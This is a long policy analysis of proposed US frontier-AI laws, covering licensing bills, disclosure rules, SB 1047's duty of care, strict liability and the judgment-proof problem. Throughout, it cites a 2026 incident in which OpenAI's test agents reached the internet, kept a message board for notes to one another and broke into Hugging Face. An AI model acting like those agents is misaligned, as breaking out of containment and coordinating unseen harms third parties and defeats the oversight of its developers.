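Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approves it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them release a model unless the government intervenes. The difference is greatest when the evidence is unclear. If two teams of testers disagree about whether a model could help build a biological weapon, an official would have to justify stopping the release under the FRONTIER Act, while the developer would have to justify going ahead under the MONITOR Act.

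Schiff gave his reasons in October, arguing that companies face a collective action problem in which a developer that spends time on safety falls behind one that doesn't, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. An approval requirement addresses this because every competitor has to wait for the same permission. But a requirement that applies only to releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of it.

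### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would cover that case. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft soon afterwards, but have not introduced a bill. Hashim and colleagues judge the Act the strongest of the three.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June could have asked about the agents' message board, but would have had to notice it first.

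CAISI could also require developers to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Limits on inputs would probably be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, whereas experts disagree about how fast capabilities are growing. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This would be a more flexible version of Casar's "skinny bill", because CAISI could revise the required level of oversight as the technology changed.

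*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill would also include civil penalties, mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, and the release describes it as a "floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Hugging Face would presumably have a claim under the liability provision even without a catastrophe.

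The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. At the pace Anthropic reported for its own research in 2026, AI research could be automated before the rules on it take effect. Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write new standards. But Congress could bring in the simpler duties sooner. Large developers already write safety frameworks for California, and they could send the same documents to the federal government within weeks.

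| Proposal | Who would test or review models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (introduced bill) | Energy Department | Deployment by a developer that has not complied with the testing program |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (outline of changes to an introduced bill) | Independent organizations | Models it finds dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (introduced bill) | Independent organizations | Any release of an advanced model without approval |
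| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models that fail federal standards or seem unacceptably dangerous |

### Who should do the checking?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have independent organizations examine developers, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. Private evaluators can pay more than the government and may find it easier to recruit people who understand frontier models, but they could come to depend on the companies they examine. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That condition would bar developers from paying for a favorable result, but they could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. A regulator could prevent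 this by assigning the evaluators itself.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objects that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter because properly testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may require classified information.

The government has capacity problems too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews one proposed framework, warns that a requirement to pass a test before release constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors. With so few companies, government testing seems the better choice,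 at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Private auditors could still do the more routine checks of whether a company follows its own procedures.

An approval law also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from delays, but it also means that an understaffed agency would approve models by default, and that a president who disliked the law could defeat it by not hiring reviewers. If the law instead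 barred deployment until the agency responded, a president could keep a model off the market by never answering the application.

### What Washington did without a statute

The Trump administration tried voluntary cooperation first. An executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that this did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

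Ten days later, on June 12, the government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the company halted access to them. The government lifted the controls on June 30 and customers regained access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, linked the controls to the hacking abilities of the Mythos and Fable models. He found it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to fall back on an export law, as Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports.

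Lieu has a point. Export law exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and people. It contains no test of whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use, and it doesn't tell a developer what evidence would get the controls lifted. The episode also shows that the US government has legal authority to halt a frontier model, with a great deal of discretion and little warning to the developer. That weakens the common claim that it has no such power. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, for example, argues that the country has no licensing, independent testing or legal authority to halt a dangerous activity for frontier AI. It is right only about licensing and independent testing.

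Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act in effect formalizes what the administration already does. If they are right, developers may have less to lose from a licensing law than they fear, because a statute could add published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would make it difficult to stop a model. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order, and no other agency could suspend the model. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

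*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes Bullock, who considers this bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials almost no power to write rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency. But he adds that someone who cares about safety might want to limit these powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse them. Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February.

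Mowshowitz is harsher, and thinks Anthropic seems to worry more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. The requirement of an imminent risk supports his criticism. A model that could help a novice build a weapon in six months' time is dangerous now, but a judge might not call the harm imminent. A fairer compromise would let officials stop a model for a few weeks without a judge's approval, but require it for anything longer. That would allow a quick response while limiting how long a president could punish a company without evidence.

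The administration returned to voluntary measures on September 29, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Most of its measures are voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

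Hiring auditors is useful even without a law. But a company that signed the accord can decide how much its auditors see, and no law requires it to act on what they find. The accord also does nothing about the collective action problem that Schiff describes, because a signer that ignored an auditor's warning would gain an advantage over one that took it seriously.

### Does disclosure stop anything?

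Critics of disclosure laws say that a published plan has never prevented an accident. SB 53 does not let officials delay a release, and it was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, doubts that anything will reduce the coming risks without "really robust interventions that actually change the incentives that companies face" (quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*).

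Defenders reply that regulators and courts cannot act on facts they don't have. Events in the summer of 2026 support this to some extent, since OpenAI's disclosure led to a shutdown bill, a Senate investigation and a lawsuit. But OpenAI voluntarily published much of what the public knows. A less forthcoming company could have said far less, and a legal duty to report matters most for such a company.

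A report can also come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after its alarm went off, well within the 15 days that California allows, but the attack was already over. A report would have been useful in late May, when an agent first reached the internet, about six weeks before the break-in. SB 53 probably didn't require one then, because nobody had been hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act's broader definition, a regulator could have argued that this was already a loss of control.

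What happened next would have depended on the powers of the official who received the report. An official with the powers in the SAFE AI Act could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests until it had secured them. Without any power to act, the official could still have telephoned the company and asked questions, which might have worked because OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing.

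Disclosure can also change behavior through the courts. The attorney general has a straightforward case against a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it, and a warning in the developer's own files could help an injured person prove carelessness. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that privately expects serious danger risks breaking the law if it tells the public there is none. These effects are slow, and they work mainly on companies that expect to still exist when they would have to pay penalties or damages.

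A disclosure law is therefore a reasonable first step but inadequate on its own. It costs little and gives a future regulator years of records to learn from, but it can't protect anyone from a developer that reports a danger accurately and releases the model anyway. New York's original ban would have covered that developer, and European law still does.

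## What would a duty of care require of AI developers?

A duty of care would require every AI developer to act as a reasonably careful company would, so it could stop honest but careless developers that disclosure laws miss. The legislature would have to decide whom developers must protect, and someone would have to decide how much care is enough.

### The four elements of negligence

Courts already impose a duty of care through the law of negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cites the state's Civil Code, under which people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. AI companies have no exemption. To win damages, an injured person must usually prove four things:

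- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take care towards people in the claimant's position.
- Breach: the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been.
- Causation: the breach led to the harm, and the harm was of a foreseeable kind.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognizes.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July break-in, its best evidence of breach would be that OpenAI restarted the tests in July although one of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in late May. Causation would be fairly easy to prove because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. It would be much harder to prove if a criminal had used a public model, since the developer could argue that the criminal would have succeeded without the model. OpenAI might also dispute that it owed a duty to a company that had no part in the test.

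A duty of care is especially hard to establish when a loss is purely financial. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved away and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover this lost income through a negligence claim, because the leak had not injured anyone on their premises or damaged their property. A cyberattack on a bank or power grid could leave far more companies in the same position.

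### What a statute can add

President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate for regulating and prosecuting tech companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Negligence law, one of the existing tools, mostly compensates people after they are hurt, and a statute can improve on it in several ways.

A statute can establish that developers owe a duty to the public, including people who have never used their models. It can let a public official sue before any damage has occurred, when no injured person could bring a claim. It can also specify what evidence courts should consider, such as the quality of a developer's tests, so that judges don't have to invent a standard for an unfamiliar technology.

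The state laws now in force require little of this. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and the New York State Senate used the same words in the bill that amended the RAISE Act. But findings only explain why a legislature acted and don't create an enforceable duty.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came closest to creating a duty of care. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but not the dollar amounts, except for inflation.

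The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model that acted with limited human oversight, if its actions would be a serious crime when done by a person. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

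Under the bill, a developer was also responsible for harm that its model "materially enabled", even if a criminal carried it out. There was an exception if the model only repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, this exception would not cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, because only specialists could have done the same with the published research. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

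The duty became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. In June 2024 a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August the bill's author, Sen. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, replaced this with "reasonable care". The new standard concerned the developer's conduct rather than the result, which matters because a company could take every sensible precaution and still be unable to assure anyone that its model was safe. Calvin explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* notes that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

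The final bill would also have barred developers, however careful, from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They could have used such a model only for training and reasonable evaluation, so they could not have used it internally to write code.

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. SB 53 has no comparable rule, which is one reason companies can now write vague frameworks. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under their control, though not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

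From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year. A senior executive would also have signed an annual statement assessing, among other things, the risk that the company's protocol was inadequate. A prosecutor could later have used that statement as evidence.

The attorney general could have sued for damages and for an injunction, a court order to do or stop something. The August amendments removed language that expressly allowed orders to delete a model, and limited fines to violations that harmed people or property, involved theft or created an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the threshold for critical harm. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times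 the maximum under SB 53.

How the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in is less clear, because its strictest rules did not cover a model in "reasonable evaluation" and OpenAI's model was in a test. The attorney general could have argued that a test with the filters off and poor containment was not reasonable. The developer's duties before training would still have applied if the model was large enough.

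### The veto and the replies

Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems were developing.

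His point about small models is good, since distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability. But SB 53, which he did sign, uses the same compute threshold. His objection about settings is weaker. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even in a homework app, because the danger comes from what the model can do and who has access to it.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, Wiener replied that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He also regretted that Newsom's office had not raised these points while there was time to amend the bill. The release includes statements from the bill's three sponsoring groups.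 Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats could appear quickly, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the tech industry's influence.

Wiener did not really answer the objection about small models. His best argument was that the veto left developers with only voluntary commitments and no binding restrictions from American policymakers. None of Newsom's reasons was an objection to requiring reasonable care, so a later bill could have kept the duty and changed the threshold. SB 53 instead kept the threshold and dropped the duty.

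### Harm to users and harm to strangers

Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a duty of care in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft. The summary in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes a duty on "AI developers". The duty is narrower in the draft itself, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. It requires chatbot developers to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms "to users of such chatbot".

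The last phrase excludes most catastrophes. The duty applies if a chatbot encourages a teenage user to commit suicide, but if the chatbot helps a user release a pathogen, the duty protects only those victims who also use the chatbot. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes a negligence standard that covers foreseeable harms "arising from their systems", which is broader than the text of the duty supports. A separate part of the draft provides for an evaluation program for advanced AI.

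Blackburn's draft is better on enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, would write rules on minimum safeguards, and both it and state attorneys general could sue. A chatbot developer would know some of what the law required, and officials could act on a missing safeguard before anyone was hurt. In *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, lists the duty among several controversial provisions in a package it thinks would hinder innovation.

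Hawley and Sen. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products. Individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. One ground for suing in the U.S. Senate text is that the developer "failed to exercise reasonable care" in designing the product. The sponsors were responding mainly to the deaths of teenagers who had talked to chatbots. The bill covers harm to a "business or consumer", so a company such as Hugging Face might be able to sue under it, but it was not written with mass casualties in mind.

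Only one federal proposal in 2026 was for a duty of care aimed directly at catastrophe. In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (a Texas Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, whereas in negligence cases the injured person usually has to prove carelessness. The secretary could also have sent government auditors to test the developer's products. The negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

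Senators reached no agreement before the election. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that they left for the recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

| Proposal | Whom the duty protects | Who could enforce it |
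|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The public, from critical harm | California's attorney general |
| Blackburn draft (discussion draft) | Users of chatbots | The FTC and state attorneys general |
| AI LEAD Act (introduced bill) | Businesses and consumers | Injured people, and federal and state attorneys general |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's proposal (under negotiation, no published text) | The public, from catastrophic risks | The commerce secretary, with a role for federal courts |

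A bill that Hawley outlined in September would ask less of developers. It would make companies liable if they designed AI agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Since recklessness requires awareness of the risk, a company that never thought about containing its agents could escape liability. Hawley would also let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards.

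The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February as SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for critical harm. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report could be held liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A careless developer that had published both documents could therefore be liable for an accident that injured ten people but not for one that killed a thousand.

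### How much care is enough?

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone on board with the harm that this would probably prevent. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, it is negligent to omit the precaution when:

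B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P × L has to be the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Take some invented figures. A developer could spend $200 million on extra testing before it releases a model, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the testing cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

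This is five times the cost of the tests, so skipping them is negligent. If the testing cuts the probability by only 0.001 percentage points, the saving is:

0.00001 × $1 trillion = $10 million

In this case, the tests cost twenty times what they save, so a reasonable developer could skip them. That would change if the tests cut the chance of harm by more than 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000.

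Nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened. Even if developers released 5,000 models with the tests and 5,000 without, the expected difference at the break-even point would be one catastrophe. Experts therefore must estimate the probability in steps, such as the chance that the model can help make a weapon, that someone will try, and that other defenses will fail. If one expert's estimate is five times the other's at each of these three steps, their final answers differ by a factor of 125. That is more than the gap between the two cases above, so two honest experts could disagree about whether the developer was negligent.

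The size of the loss is uncertain too. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even probability falls to one in 50,000.

Hand's test is more useful for cheap precautions. If better monitoring of test environments cost $1 million, it would be worth buying even if it cut the probability of a $1 trillion loss by only slightly more than one in a million. Few experts would confidently estimate a smaller reduction than that. Monitoring the notes that AI agents leave for one another and checking that a test environment has no route to the internet are probably both in this category. The test is much less helpful for the most expensive decisions, such as whether to delay a model for six months.

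In practice, American judges usually ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, and juries seldom calculate anything. SB 1047 would have directed courts to consider four kinds of evidence: how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A court can assess all of these without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But a developer with good paperwork can still make a dangerous decision, which is probably why the bill made the four factors relevant but not conclusive.

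### A flexible standard or a vague one?

The main advantage of a duty of reasonable care is that it covers dangers legislators did not foresee. No rule written in 2024 would have required developers to look for a message board that agents had set up in a software service, but a duty of care covers that danger without amendment. Once OpenAI had published what happened, any developer that ignored the same warning sign would find it hard to claim it had been careful.

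The standard also adjusts to the size of the danger. A developer whose agents can break into other companies' systems needs far more precautions than one whose model can barely write working code. A compute threshold would treat the two developers alike if their training runs were the same size.

A developer deciding whether to release a model next week needs to know what the law requires now. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" under the Senate proposal, and the negotiators may not have known either. Most areas of negligence law become clearer as courts decide many cases. Drivers, for example, know roughly what careful driving means after a century of lawsuits over collisions. Catastrophes are too rare for this, and the first court decision on what reasonable care required might come only after the disaster the duty was supposed to prevent.

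Juries also judge carelessness with hindsight. A risk that experts had dismissed can look obvious after it has killed people. A company that fears being judged this way may take precautions that are expensive and easy to show to a jury but not very useful. Lawsuits brought before any harm partly avoid this problem, since nobody yet knows whether the harm will occur.

The best remedy for a vague duty of care is to add a few exact rules. Blackburn's draft does this by having the FTC set minimum safeguards, and a frontier law could give the same job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meeting the minimum should not be a complete defense, because a developer that found a new danger could then ignore it until the regulator updated the safeguards.

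A different criticism is that even perfect care may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, proposes strict liability on the premise that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

### Should common practice count as reasonable?

A developer accused of negligence will often reply that its competitors do the same, but a court can still hold it liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather warnings and could have taken shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

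Courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors, whose customary practice largely sets the standard of care. AI developers could ask for the same treatment, since jurors know even less about training a frontier model than about surgery. But medicine has many practitioners, long experience and licensing boards, while frontier AI has about five leading developers, all under pressure to release models quickly. If each of them skips an expensive test because the others do, the custom reflects competition more than expert judgment.

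In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported breaches, so poor containment seems to have been fairly common. If common practice were a defense, each company could have cited the others' poor containment to excuse its own.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies made a related argument in a September letter to Senate leaders, asking that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. A duty of care based on industry custom would let the companies set those standards indirectly. Hawley has a similar concern about letting AI companies write their own regulations, and about an antitrust exemption that would make it easier for them to work together. Companies that are allowed to agree on safety practices could choose ones that cost them little.

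Industry custom is still useful as evidence against a developer. A company that omits a precaution its competitors take should have to explain why, because their experience shows that the precaution is practical. SB 1047 would have allowed this comparison, which could have raised standards. For example, a court applying the bill's factors could have asked why other developers had not adopted a waiting period like Anthropic's.

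## Can liability deter a harm too large to pay for?

A duty of care works largely through the threat of damages. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, its developer faces expected damages of $200 million and should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. The developer, which knows its own model best, can choose the precautions without an official having to do so.

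Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to build AI policy around this idea. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view that tort law, which compensates people for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. But he thinks current tort law is defective because it usually requires proof of negligence and rarely allows damages beyond the victim's loss.

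### Who pays when nobody was careless?

To hold a developer liable for negligence, a court must find that the developer took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it only has to find that the developer's model or activity caused the harm. Some risk usually remains after every reasonable precaution, and strict liability shifts that risk from victims, who bear it under negligence, to the developer.

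The choice between negligence and strict liability can therefore affect whether a company releases a model at all. Suppose a careful developer expects a profit of $150 million from a model that still has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so releasing the model does more harm than good on average unless other people gain at least $50 million from it. A developer liable only for negligence would release it anyway, because a careful company would owe nothing. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $50 million and would not release it.

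American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that developing frontier AI should be treated the same way. Courts usually reserve this rule for uncommon activities. Using AI is now common, but training a frontier model is not, so a judge could rule either way. A statute could settle the question, and the SAFE AI Act's clause on unintended actions against third parties seems to be an attempt to do so.

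The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would combine the two kinds of liability. A developer would be liable for carelessness, and also strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The bill covers misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen. It also counts financial injury as harm, so a person who lost income in a cyberattack might be able to claim. Companies might not be able to, because the bill gives the right to sue only to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, even though it refers to harm to a business.

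The strict liability clause also has a gap, because the claimant must prove that the product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it. This would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had not released the main model involved. The bill would also apply to harm done before it became law, which could raise due process concerns, according to National Law Review. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 and, like the other federal bills, will lapse in January.

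### The judgment-proof problem

Neither kind of liability can take more from a company than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to incentives. In his model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes:

x + p(x) × L

A company with assets A, smaller than L, can lose only A. If it cares only about its average profit, it minimizes:

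x + p(x) × A

A developer worth $300 billion whose model caused $5 trillion of harm could pay at most 6% of the damages. Suppose a testing program would cut the probability of this catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

Value to society: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

Value to the developer: 0.001 × $300 billion = $300 million

If the program costs $1 billion, it is worth far more than that to society, but the developer loses $700 million by running it. The developer also gains nothing from a precaution that would limit the harm to $1 trillion, because the harm would bankrupt it either way.

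The $300 billion figure is realistic but dated. It was OpenAI's valuation in March 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic could go public at more than $1 trillion. On paper, a company worth $1 trillion could pay 20% of the harm in this example, but its shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe, and much of an AI company's value lies in its code and its staff, who can leave.

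Shavell also found that a negligence rule can make an underfunded company more careful than strict liability does. Suppose the $1 billion testing program cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.3%. Under strict liability, the program would reduce the developer's expected loss from $1.2 billion to $900 million. That saves less than the tests cost, so the developer skips them. Under negligence, running the tests would free the developer from liability, so it would spend $1 billion to avoid the entire expected loss of $1.2 billion.

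This depends on the developer being confident that a court would recognize its care. If it thought there was a one-in-four chance a jury would find it negligent anyway, running the tests would cost it $1.225 billion on average, and it would skip them again. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when precautions require spending rather than effort, strict liability leads to more care than negligence, the opposite of Shavell's result. Theory alone doesn't settle which rule is better for a company that can't pay.

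Both rules also depend on somebody suing. Relatives can claim for a death, but a pandemic could kill whole families, and an AI system that escaped human control might leave no working courts, so in the worst cases the developer can expect to pay nothing.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that a lack of assets is the main reason AI companies take too little care. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion liability, though many start-ups could not. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter more, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. His view is plausible for a harm of $20 billion, but even the richest companies would struggle to pay for a harm of $5 trillion. His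 argument also casts doubt on liability in general, because founders who believe they are deciding humanity's future may not be thinking much about damages.

### Proving what the model did

A claimant must still connect the harm to a developer. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, examines this problem, but only for harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on July 7, 2026. The statement is not binding, but judges will probably pay attention to it because there are few court decisions on AI harm.

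The taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with most AI harms, mainly through contracts and negligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it thinks a developer or the business using its system is "highly likely" to be liable for what the system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that hacking by its agents was unforeseeable.

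Misuse by a criminal is different. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce compared an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable for a stabbing because the attacker made an independent decision. The developer would be in a similar position unless its model was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse it could and should have stopped. The more purposes a model has, the more extreme the facts would have to be for its developer to be liable.

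This is a serious weakness for catastrophic harm, because frontier models are the most general-purpose models. The comparison with knives is also poor. One knife can't start a pandemic, and a knife maker can't prevent a particular use of the knife, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also questions the comparison, because the misuse of AI could be much more serious and widespread. But it adds that English courts are very reluctant to find that anyone owes a duty to an indefinite group of people, which is what the victims of a pandemic would be.

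Even a careless developer may avoid liability if nobody can prove that it caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a terrorist made a pathogen with advice from three models, each developer could argue that the other two models would have been enough, and all three might avoid liability.

English judges have sometimes relaxed the test. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. A similar approach might help people injured by the pathogen, but English courts have not applied it outside personal injury, so it might not help a bank ruined by a cyberattack.

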